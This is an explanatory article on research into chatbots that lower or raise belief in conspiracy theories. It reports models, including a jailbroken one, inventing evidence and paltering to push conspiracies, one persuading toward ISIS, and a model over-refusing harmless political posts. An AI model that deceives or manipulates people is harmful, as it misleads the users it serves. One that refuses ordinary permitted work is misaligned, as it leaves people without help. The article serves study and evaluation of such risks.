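# Thomas Costello on AI persuasion: correcting false beliefs and spreading them

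## The debunking study and what Costello hopes AI can correct

Thomas Costello is a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University who studies what people believe and what it takes to change their minds. He led a 2024 study in the journal *Science* in which short conversations with a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. He and several co-authors have since tested whether a chatbot can raise belief in them just as well.

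A chatbot of this kind runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and writes replies in conversation. A conspiracy theory is a claim that powerful people secretly coordinated to bring something about. Most such claims are false, but some are true, so a chatbot that talked everyone out of every conspiracy theory would sometimes talk them out of a true belief. Debunking means arguing against a conspiracy theory, and the case for using AI to correct false beliefs begins with how well a chatbot did this.

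### The 2024 experiments

Psychologists had reasons to expect facts to do very little against conspiracy theories. On a popular account, people adopt these theories to meet psychological needs, such as making a frightening world look orderly, so a few facts won't change the mind of someone who at some level wants to believe. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that the sceptics who argue with committed believers don't know enough to answer them. Such believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and two believers in the same theory may rely on different evidence, so a general rebuttal can miss them both. A language model has the breadth to answer most of these points, and it can respond to the one a person has just made.

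To test this, the researchers ran two experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described a theory in their own words and gave the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, condensed the description into one sentence, the participant's "focal conspiracy." Participants gave it a belief score from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 50 and randomly assigned the remaining participants to one of two kinds of conversation. With about 60% of them, the model used their score and stated reasons to try to argue them out of the theory. The others talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted three rounds and took 8.4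 minutes on average, and participants then rated the focal conspiracy again.

In Study 1, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). Study 2 left out an opening questionnaire that might have suggested conspiracy theories to participants, and the difference was 12.3 points. *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble*, an article by Bittel from Carnegie Mellon, reports that the effect was four to five times larger than the team had expected and that the researchers rechecked all their data.

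Costello and others usually describe the effect as a 20% reduction, meaning 20% of the starting score. The Study 1 figures imply that the average participant in the debunking group started at roughly 80 and finished in the 60s, still on the believing side of the scale. About 27% of that group ended below 50, meaning they had become sceptical of their own theory, compared with 2.4% of the controls. Most of the others became less sure of their theory. That is still a large effect for an eight-minute conversation about a belief that people had chosen themselves.

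The effect also lasted. When the researchers followed up with Study 1 participants after ten days and two months, they found no significant change from the scores right after the conversation. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, a gap of 12.7 points would remain. In Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024), Costello called the chatbot "not a miracle cure" and said more experiments were needed to replicate the lasting effect.

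Belief in political theories also fell, by about 11 points for theories of fraud in the 2020 US election and by about 12 for theories about COVID-19. Belief in other conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed fell slightly, by about 3 points.

Lies could also have produced these results, so the researchers checked the model's accuracy separately. They hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims in representative conversations from the 11 main kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias. The researchers also looked at the roughly two dozen participants (about 1.2%) who had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The model had the same instruction to argue against these theories, but belief in them did not fall significantly. The estimated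 change was an increase of 6.5 points, with an interval from −39 to +52, so it is very weak evidence on its own. The contrast with the other theories, about 21 points, was statistically significant, which is encouraging despite the small sample.

### Theories about events still unfolding

Many of the best-known conspiracy theories are decades old, so investigators have had time to write rebuttals that a model can learn from. A theory about last week's news is harder to debunk because there may be almost no evidence on either side.

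Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, report two experiments of this kind. The first began three days after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024, and the second six days after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covers 472 US adults from the first and 1,042 from the second, all of whom held conspiratorial views of the event. Half of the participants chatted for at least five rounds with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to talk them out of the theory. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts about the event. The remaining quarter debated with the model about cats and dogs.

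Belief in the focal conspiracy fell by 7.0 points more in the debunking group than in the cats-and-dogs group after the Trump shooting, and by 7.5 points more after the Kirk shooting. These effects are around half the size of the 2024 effect. The debunking conversation also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did, so it seems to have added something beyond the facts. The comparison with the list is less certain in the Trump experiment because 32 people quit during the debunking conversation, while nobody quit the list. The researchers counted the quitters' beliefs as unchanged, but under the most pessimistic assumptions, the conversation could have had no advantage over the list.

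Because so little was known after the Trump shooting, the model relied less on facts than it had in conversations about older theories, and more on the case for waiting, on reliable sources and on questions that invited people to reflect. After the Kirk shooting, when more was known about the gunman, its arguments were much closer to the usual ones. But it made a serious error in 34 conversations, telling participants that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding those conversations does not materially change the immediate results. Still, a nearly perfect score on old theories does not guarantee accuracy on new ones, because the model may lack information about recent events.

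It is unclear whether such a conversation protects people against the next theory. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, police charged a second man with trying to kill him, and participants who had gone through the debunking had about half the odds of thinking that the truth about this new event would stay hidden. The Kirk experiment had a similar follow-up after a shooting at a church in Michigan, but the researchers found no such effect. Costello and colleagues call the evidence suggestive and present the two experiments as case studies. They point out that an unfolding event may turn out to be a real conspiracy, in which case one would hope that the debunking fails. They expect it to fail where evidence of the conspiracy is available. In the first week there may be none, and advice to wait for reliable sources would then help the conspirators.

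### AI as "epistemic hygiene"

Costello's hopes for the technology go well beyond conspiracy theories. He set them out most fully in American University's *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories*, an interview from his time as a professor there. About 65,000 people had by then tried DebunkBot, the public version of the study's chatbot. He starts from the idea that spreading a lie takes less work than refuting one, which he calls the "bullshit asymmetry principle." A person who hears a strange claim at dinner would need an evening's reading to answer it, which most people won't do. An AI can answer on the spot, and its corrections can spread as fast as the lie.

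Costello also points to a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died after a COVID vaccination. Millions of people saw the story, though the vaccine probably did not cause the death. He thinks that true but misleading stories like this one probably did more harm than invented ones. A fact-checker who only sorts statements into true and false would let the headline through, but a chatbot could supply the missing context.

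Costello's advice to ordinary people is modest. He likes the idea of AI as "epistemic hygiene", a habit like brushing one's teeth, in which people who hear a wacky claim ask ChatGPT about it without having to trust the answer completely. He also suggested to Bittel that people could use DebunkBot to find their own blind spots or as an outside mediator in an argument, and he pointed out that an AI model, unlike a human debater, is "tireless".

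Recent evidence on ordinary chatbots gives this advice some support. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put false narratives from China, Iran and Russia to popular chatbots. The chatbots mostly debunked the narratives and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse, so glancing at those is a poorer way to follow Costello's advice than asking a chatbot.

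In the American University interview, Costello called the picture of AI helping people to think clearly "an optimistic version of the future". He said there are also pessimistic versions, in which AI spreads misinformation faster than AI can stop it, and that "it's hard to know what will happen". The pessimistic versions matter to his own argument, because AI removes the asymmetry between lying and refuting only if the refuters have it and the liars don't. Once both sides can produce fluent, tailored arguments with little effort, any advantage for the truth has to come from something other than speed.

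### Who would open such a chatbot

The participants in the 2024 study were American survey-takers paid to talk to the chatbot. Costello and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for tests in other countries and among people who do not take surveys. Paid participants might also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. In the 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues reply that earlier work found little of this behavior in anonymous online experiments, and that participants would be unlikely to remember to keep it up for a month or two. That reply seems right, but it does not show that survey-takers are typical of believers.

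Among participants who rated their theory most important to their worldview, the 2024 effect was only 5.8 points, with an interval that barely excluded zero. Other work has been more hopeful. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. Belief fell most among those who began with the strongest denial, though they also had the most room to change. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, also reports a lasting reduction in antisemitic conspiracy beliefs in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. None of these studies specifically recruited people active in conspiracy groups, and the *Science* paper lists such people as an untested case.

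Costello and colleagues wrote in 2024 that "all, or even many, entrenched believers" were unlikely to start a conversation with a debunking chatbot. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist at the University of Kent who studies conspiracy theories, told Axios that the chatbots would themselves become the subject of new conspiracy theories and scare off the people they were meant to help. To reach believers who would not seek out a chatbot, the 2024 paper proposed AI replies to internet searches and social media posts. Rand has since told The Wall Street Journal that the team has built bots for the social network Bluesky that assess a post when somebody tags them. Other people reading the thread also see the reply. However, a public correction requested by a stranger is very different from the private conversations measured in the experiments, which participants had agreed to.

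Communication scholars raise a broader objection. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own close reading of the transcripts from the 2024 study, focusing on the people who resisted. Some of these participants thought the chatbot naive. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows," one complained. Others were angry, and one was "sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses". Wardle and colleagues argue that ratings before and after the conversation cannot capture any of this. The outcome may depend on what a person imagines the machine to be, and every conversation is different, so the experimenters never really control what they are testing. The scholars also worry that resisters may leave with stronger beliefs or a lasting distrust of all chatbots.

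Because participants were randomly assigned, the study still shows that the conversations lowered belief on average, and Wardle and colleagues accept that experiments are good at establishing this. They question why the conversations worked and what harm they did to the people who hated them. The 2024 data are partly reassuring about harm: a search for subgroups that responded differently found average declines of 7 to 21 points and no subgroup whose belief rose. But a subgroup average can hide individuals whose belief strengthened, a possibility that Wardle and colleagues raise but did not measure. Costello and his co-authors acknowledged in the *Science* paper that it was hard to confirm why the conversations worked, and later experiments by Costello's group point to facts and evidence as the main ingredient. The dispute has been friendly, and Wardle and colleagues thank Costello and both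 his co-authors for supporting their analysis.

Their article also reprints the instructions the chatbot received in 2024, which were to persuade the participant, encourage reflection and use simple language. The chatbot was not told to be accurate. Its accuracy was nearly perfect anyway, but another model, or the same one with a different goal, might have been less accurate.

In the *Science* paper, Costello and colleagues warned that without suitable guardrails (the training and rules a developer uses to try to stop a model from giving harmful answers), it was "entirely possible" that such models could also talk people into dubious beliefs. They added that lies might make for more compelling arguments, in which case a model with looser guardrails could be more persuasive than a careful one. They said the key question was whether AI persuasion works as well for false content as it does for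 true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) later took up this question in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by having models argue for conspiracy theories.

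## Evidence that the same models can spread conspiracy theories

How worrying this is depends on why the debunking conversations worked. If people changed their minds because the chatbot seemed neutral and well-meaning, a chatbot that pushed conspiracy theories might stop persuading them once they noticed what it was doing. But if they changed their minds because it gave them a lot of relevant evidence, invented evidence might work too, as long as they couldn't tell it was invented.

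### What makes the conversations persuasive

In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 participants. Belief still fell when the researchers told people that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, and when they had it keep its answers short or offer facts without trying to persuade in any other way. The effect disappeared only when they told the AI to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence.

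The evidence could still have been more persuasive because it came from a machine, which has no obvious political side and may make it less embarrassing to admit a mistake. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* by telling some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others, who used the same chatbot, that they were talking to an "expert". In the second group, 45% later described the expert in terms that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI. The label made no significant difference to how far belief fell, even when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI. In Nautilus' *Conspiracy Theorists Can Be Deprogrammed* (2025), Costello concluded that people were changing their minds "in response to information, rather than primarily because they trust AI".

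The messenger matters in some settings, though. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots work even though people see them as AI, which suggests that the label makes them slightly less persuasive. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a stronger effect. People who perceived a chatbot as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again. So distrust offers some protection against being persuaded, but only when people have a reason to distrust the chatbot.

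The largest study of what makes AI persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers randomly assigned each conversation a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. Giving lots of facts and evidence worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Strategies that led the models to make more checkable claims also persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point.

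The researchers found that about 81% of the claims were accurate overall, but they estimated that about 30% were inaccurate for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies.

The false claims may not be what made the models persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. They also found no link between persuasion and the number of false claims after accounting for the total number of claims. This suggests that the errors were mostly a by-product of making so many claims. However, the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive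 determined lying could be.

The same study suggests that a liar might not need one of the best models. A small open model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose the most promising of at least a dozen possible replies at each turn. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't quite show that someone could do this without a large company's technology. But the small model could run on a laptop, and its developer couldn't stop it from arguing for a falsehood.

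### Better evidence or better lies

If evidence is what persuades people, a chatbot could be either worse or better at arguing for false claims than for true ones. The hopeful prediction is that it would be worse. Research shows that people are less gullible than is often assumed and that strong arguments move them more than weak ones, and true claims usually have more and better evidence behind them. The pessimistic prediction is that it would be better, because a chatbot that lies can invent whatever evidence would convince the listener, such as a leaked document, while one that debunks is limited to the evidence that exists.

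Some earlier experiments had already suggested that AI can persuade people of false claims. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations made people about 14 percentage points less accurate at judging news headlines. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a quiz in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. But people's quiz answers and judgments of headlines may be much easier to change than their views on a theory they have wondered about for years.

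### Arguing both sides of the same theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the two predictions on conspiracy theories in a paper they first released as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* and revised in July 2026. They asked American adults to name a theory they were unsure about, and kept only those who gave it a belief score between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a conversation in which the model argued either against the theory (debunking) or for it, which they called "bunking". In both cases they told the model to make the most compelling case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. A typical conversation lasted five to six minutes.

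Choosing unsure people makes the comparison between debunking and bunking fair. If the researchers had tried debunking on believers and bunking on sceptics, a difference in the results might have come from the many other differences between believers and sceptics rather than from the arguments. A believer who starts at 95 also has almost no room to move up, while people near the middle can move either way. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start. Because the participants were unsure, the experiments don't directly test whether a chatbot could turn a firm sceptic into a believer or make a committed believer even more certain.

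Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a jailbroken model, meaning one whose guardrails had been removed. Bunking raised belief by almost 14 points and debunking lowered it by about 12, but the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Study 2 had 814 participants and used the standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered to the public. It was about as willing to argue for conspiracy theories as the jailbroken model, and the results were nearly the same, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. In both studies, an unsure person's final belief score was about 25 points higher when the model had been told to argue for the conspiracy theory than when it had been told to argue against it. Bunking also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that had not been discussed, and debunking lowered it.

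Unlike the 2024 study, these studies had no control group that talked about cats and dogs. Some of the change in each group's beliefs might therefore have happened without any persuasion, so the exact size of either effect is less certain than the 25-point gap between bunking and debunking. Still, this seems unlikely to explain much of the change, because the two groups moved in opposite directions.

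A more serious problem is that participants chose their own theories, and some, such as the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, were not clearly false. If some of the theories had good evidence behind them, the equal results are weaker evidence that lies persuade as well as the truth. But bunking also worked on theories with very little evidence. Among the few participants in Study 1 who discussed the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, bunking raised belief by about 19 points.

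These results may also understate what newer models can do. Study 2 used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March 2025 version was clearly more persuasive on political issues, moving opinion by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August version.

### From 49 to 99 to 10

One participant in the bunking group was unsure whether the government sprays "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly hidden in the white trails behind aircraft, to control people's behaviour, and gave the theory a score of 49. GPT-4o endorsed it in its first message. It described secret government spraying programmes, cited "classified documents" and listed metals that independent laboratories had supposedly found in air samples. Later messages added claims of damage to health and wildlife and encouraged the participant's growing anger. By the end, the participant was writing that "everyone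 needs to stand up and help with change", and the score had risen to 99.

The participant then received the same correction as everyone else in the bunking group, and the score dropped to 10. This is an extreme case, as the earlier rise was about four times the average. But it shows how little a near-certain score can mean a few minutes after a conversation, since the same person went from one end of the scale to the other without learning anything they could easily check.

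### Why people did not notice

People generally liked the bunking AI. In Study 1, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. They rated the two as about equally unbiased. Study 2 showed the same pattern. One likely reason is that participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so the debunking AI had to challenge their judgement while the bunking AI could agree with it.

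Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose slightly more after bunking (0.51 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37), even though the chatbot was more deceptive in those conversations. Across all four studies in the paper, people who trust AI were easier to persuade in either direction, although frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. The ratings are less settled than the belief scores, because when the researchers pooled the four studies, the debunking AI came out slightly ahead on both ratings and trust. The paper's discussion says the opposite, so the finding that the bunking AI did better on these measures is best limited to the GPT-4o experiments.

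Costello and colleagues explain the results by arguing that people "cannot audit veracity mid-conversation". In their view, a steady supply of claims that look factual persuades people, and false claims can look as factual as true ones. The pace of the conversations makes this plausible, since the models typically made 10 to 20 specific claims for their side in under six minutes, and hardly anyone could look up that many without stopping the conversation. In Study 1, about 27% of the bunking AI's supporting claims were probably false, compared with 12% of the debunking AI's, but participants still thought the bunking AI had the better arguments.

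Newer experiments suggest that this argument holds for people who are unsure but less well for others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had models argue with people about questions in physics, logic, probability and general knowledge. Each question had a known answer, unlike conspiracy theories that might be true. Among people who were 50% confident in their answer, the models were only about 1 percentage point more successful when arguing for the truth. Among people who were 90% confident, the advantage was about 17 points. Confidence made people much harder to talk out of a right answer, but it had much less effect when their answer was wrong.

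If the same is true of conspiracy theories, a bunking AI would have more trouble persuading a confident sceptic than it had with the participants in Studies 1 and 2. This is only slightly reassuring, because people mostly ask chatbots about things they are unsure of. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Being misled gave participants little protection either. When nobody told them the correct answers, a model that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row was just as persuasive in the fifth round as one that had been right every time. Even when the experimenters revealed the correct answer after each round, unsure participants still accepted the consistently wrong model's next answer 61% of the time.

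### Large changes of mind and corrections

Debunking produced large changes in belief more often than bunking did, which the averages don't show. In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, about twice the share that bunking moved that far. Bunking more often produced small shifts. It seems to have persuaded many people that their theory might have something to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give theirs up almost completely. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since participants started slightly above the middle on average and so had a little more room to fall than to rise. Even so, large changes probably matter most for what people go on to do.

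It is also encouraging that a correction more than reversed the increase in belief. After the bunking conversation, participants read that the AI might have given them false information, then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o that had the full transcript and answered the false claims one by one. Belief fell to about 6 points below its level before the experiment in Study 1 and about 3 points below it in Study 2.

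But this correction took place under nearly ideal conditions. It came within minutes, the second chatbot had access to the first one's exact claims, and participants had just learned that the first one might have deceived them. Someone misled at home would probably have none of these advantages, and might never find out that anything needed correcting.

It is also unclear how long the correction lasts. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews earlier studies of ordinary fact-checks, which found mixed results. In one study across four countries, the improvement was still detectable after two weeks, but the effects of fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Britain and Canada disappeared within weeks.

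Nobody has measured how long the effect of bunking lasts without a correction, because the researchers corrected all participants before they left. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of persuasion. In the 2024 study, the effect of debunking had not significantly faded after two months. For political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If bunking fades as quickly as the effect on political opinions did, an average participant in Study 2 would still be about 4 or 5 points more convinced of their theory a month after a six-minute conversation.

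## Whether truthfulness instructions and guardrails prevent misuse

In Studies 1 and 2, the researchers told the models they could invent evidence. If much of the persuasion came from invented evidence, a developer might make bunking far less effective just by forbidding it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in Study 3 of the same paper.

### Telling the model to be truthful

Study 3 had 818 participants and repeated Study 2 with a different system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). The researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and added a truth constraint, an instruction that GPT-4o "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". The model still had to argue for the theory with about half of the participants and against it with the rest.

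Bunking now raised belief by only 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2. Debunking lowered it by 10.98 points, almost as much as before. So with a short instruction, debunking changed belief more than bunking did, which had not been the case in the first two studies.

Part of the change occurred because the model less often tried to persuade people as instructed. GPT-4o declined to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the bunking conversations. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts. According to the first version of the paper, belief fell by about 14 points in these conversations, so they worked like debunking and lowered the average for the bunking group.

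When the model did comply, its arguments were also weaker. Judging from the averages, bunking raised belief by about 8 points in those conversations, roughly a third less than in Study 2. By this estimate, the refusals and the weaker arguments each explain about half of the drop.

Even the 8 points may overstate the effect of truthful bunking. If the model mostly declined to argue for the theories with the least evidence, the ones it did argue for were easier to defend. So the researchers estimated which debunking conversations were about theories the model would have agreed to argue for, and compared only those with the bunking conversations in which it complied. Bunking still had the smaller effect, by 3.2 points, but the interval ran from 0.2 to 6.1. A model that sticks to accurate facts is therefore probably less persuasive when it argues for a conspiracy theory than against one, but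 the difference may be small.

The researchers did not preregister Study 3 separately, which would have meant recording their planned analysis before collecting the data, and they label all its results exploratory. This is a fairly minor weakness because they reused Study 2's preregistered design and chose the new prompt in advance. A bigger weakness is that they did not randomly assign people to Study 2 or Study 3, and the participants in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. Still, debunking worked about equally well in both studies, so the younger group doesn't seem to have been harder to persuade in general.

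The researchers removed the permission to lie and added the instruction to be truthful at the same time, so it is also unclear which change mattered. Most people who ask a chatbot to argue for a conspiracy theory would probably neither permit it to lie nor tell it to be truthful, and none of the paper's four studies tested a prompt like that.

### Misleading people with true statements

Belief still rose under the truth constraint, although the model mostly stopped saying false things. The researchers measured accuracy with Perplexity's Sonar Pro, an AI system with web search that scored each claim from 0 (false) to 100 (true). In the first version of the paper, bunking conversations averaged 77 in Study 2 and 90 in Study 3, where debunking conversations averaged 91.

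An AI fact-checker scored more than 127,000 claims across the four studies, too many for a professional to check. It makes mistakes, and its scores are less trustworthy than the verdicts of the professional who checked 128 claims for the 2024 study, but Costello and colleagues cite evidence that its verdicts track those of human fact-checkers.

The researchers think the model was paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A model can palter by picking out suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two facts together so that they seem connected. For example, a model arguing for chemtrails could say that the CIA once ran secret experiments on people, and that aircraft sometimes release chemicals into clouds to make rain. Both statements are true, but neither is evidence that airliners are spraying the public. The headline about the doctor who died after a COVID vaccination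 misled people in the same way.

Checking claims one by one misses paltering because the false part is the conclusion the listener draws, which the model may never state. A fact-checker would have to look at the whole argument and work out what it leaves out. This takes much more knowledge of the subject, and people will disagree more about the answer.

Jones and colleagues found signs of this disagreement in experiments on questions with known answers. Their human and AI judges agreed less often about which statements were misleading than about any other feature of the conversations. Misleading statements and flattery were the only features still associated with successful persuasion after the researchers accounted for the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that paltering may be effective as well as hard to spot.

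However, models do not seem to rely on paltering alone when they are free to lie. The AI persuaders in the same experiments made false statements in 51% of conversations and misleading ones in 37%. Only 1.4% of all conversations, including those with human persuaders, contained misleading statements but no false ones. A truth constraint may therefore push models towards a form of deception that they would otherwise rarely use on its own.

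Some of the 4.55-point rise may not come from deception. Someone who hears accurate evidence for a theory that is not clearly false, such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19, may be right to believe it a little more. In the first version of the paper, even the most accurate quarter of bunking conversations in Study 3 raised belief by 8.2 points. That could be because misleading people with true statements works well, or because the model had more facts to cite for the more plausible theories.

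### Four models with their normal guardrails

Whoever writes the prompt has to include the truth constraint. Developers can also train a model to resist bad instructions, but GPT-4o's training did almost nothing to stop it from arguing for conspiracy theories. Study 4 tested whether newer models resisted better.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,272 people to bunking or debunking and to one of four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, xAI's Grok 4 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Google upgraded to version 3.1 during the study. Each model had its developer's default safety settings and the same prompts as in Studies 1 and 2, including permission to invent evidence. The models wrote about twice as much per conversation as GPT-4o had, and a typical conversation lasted almost ten minutes. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which debunking changed much more than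 bunking did.

GPT-5.2 complied in 21.4% of its bunking conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to persuade. A refusal alone would be unlikely to lower belief that much, so the model probably argued against many of the theories. The other three models mostly complied and raised belief, and Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of its conversations.

This is good evidence that a company can sell a capable model that resists bunking even when the prompt tells it to lie, but weaker evidence that such a model favours the truth. A model that argued against every conspiracy theory, including the true ones, would get the same low compliance score as one that weighed the evidence for each.

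The researchers did not test a truth constraint on any of the four models in Study 4, so the evidence that such a constraint weakens bunking comes from GPT-4o alone. A more capable model might follow the constraint better, but it might also be better at finding true facts that mislead.

### Extreme topics and conspiracy theories

Researchers cannot ethically test the most dangerous kinds of persuasion on people, such as talking them into terrorism. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, including Costello, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring only whether a model tries to persuade. In its test, the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation, researchers instruct a model to convince someone of a statement. The model then talks to a second model, which plays a person who thinks the statement is almost certainly false. A third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade.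 The 600 topics range from "cake is better than pie" through conspiracy theories to mass murder.

To check the third model's judgements, three researchers labelled a sample of messages. The model's judgements matched the researchers' majority verdict 84% of the time, even though the sample left out plain refusals, which are the easiest cases. Using other models as the judge changed the scores by several points but not the overall pattern.

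In 2025, every model tried to persuade on the harmless topics, and most did so on conspiracy theories too. On the 100 clearly harmful topics, GPT-4o tried 59 times in one comparison, yet it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on around 30% of the harmful topics, and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade the simulated person to join the terrorist group ISIS. Developers seem to have trained their models not to help with a crime but paid less attention to whether the models would persuade someone else to commit one.

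The researchers told Google about the most extreme results. Soon afterward, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing than earlier versions to persuade people on extreme topics, according to the researchers' summary of the work, *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025).

That improvement did not last. In February 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests to argue for torture and child sexual abuse. Gemini tried to persuade on about 90% of the clearly harmful topics when it did little reasoning before answering, but on about 25% when it did a lot. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had improved to nearly zero on such topics, regardless of how much reasoning they did.

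In the same retest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements about undermining human control of AI. In Study 4, Opus 4.5 almost never argued for atrocities, while its successor, Opus 4.6, argued for conspiracy theories 97% of the time. One likely reason developers treat the two differently is that a request to argue for murder is easy to recognise as harmful, while a request to argue for a conspiracy theory can look like debate practice or a writer's research, and the theory may even be true.

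The results for OpenAI's models are harder to explain. GPT-5.1 rarely refused to argue for conspiracy theories in the retest, but GPT-5.2 usually refused in Study 4. OpenAI may have changed the model's training between the two versions, or the permission to invent evidence, which only Study 4 gave, may have made the request look more suspicious.

Google DeepMind (2026) has since added "harmful manipulation" to the dangerous abilities it tracks in its models, and tested Gemini 3 Pro for it. But the threshold concerns changes in belief and behaviour that could lead to severe harm, so a model that persuades people the Moon landings were fake might never reach it.

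### Tests of more recent models

Developers have replaced all four models in Study 4, and nobody has repeated the study with their successors. The closest recent test, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026), is about propaganda. In July 2026, it asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-backed sources. It counted a model as complying if its post repeated the claim at full strength or made it more harmful.

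Claude Opus 5 complied 13.2% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.5% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 63.8%. Three small models from the French company Mistral complied about 90% of the time, and most of their responses made the claim worse, for example by inventing details. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but never made the claim worse, and it toned the claim down in about a third of cases.

These figures suggest that Anthropic's newer models resist at least one kind of misuse fairly well. But the researchers also asked for posts stating harmless facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and Claude Opus 5 complied with only 70% of those requests, compared with 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So part of Claude's good score comes from a general tendency to refuse political posts. Opus 5 also complied with more of the propaganda requests than the previous version, Opus 4.8, which complied with only about 3%,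 so, as with Gemini, guardrails may weaken from one version to the next.

The test has two other limits as evidence about bunking. Quelle and colleagues requested single posts, while in the bunking experiments the model responded to each person's doubts in conversation. The claims in the posts also did not have to be false, because the researchers wanted to know whether a model would help a state campaign at all.

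*DeflectBench* (2026) reports a smaller test that found similar differences between companies. GPT-5.5 refused about 53% of requests for deliberately fallacious rhetoric, while Grok 4.3 refused about 0.1%. Someone who wants misleading arguments can therefore avoid one company's guardrail by switching to another company's model.

### Ordinary questions about conspiracy theories

In all of these tests, someone tries to get misleading material out of a model. Most people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory are probably just curious, and a guardrail could fail them without anyone intending it.

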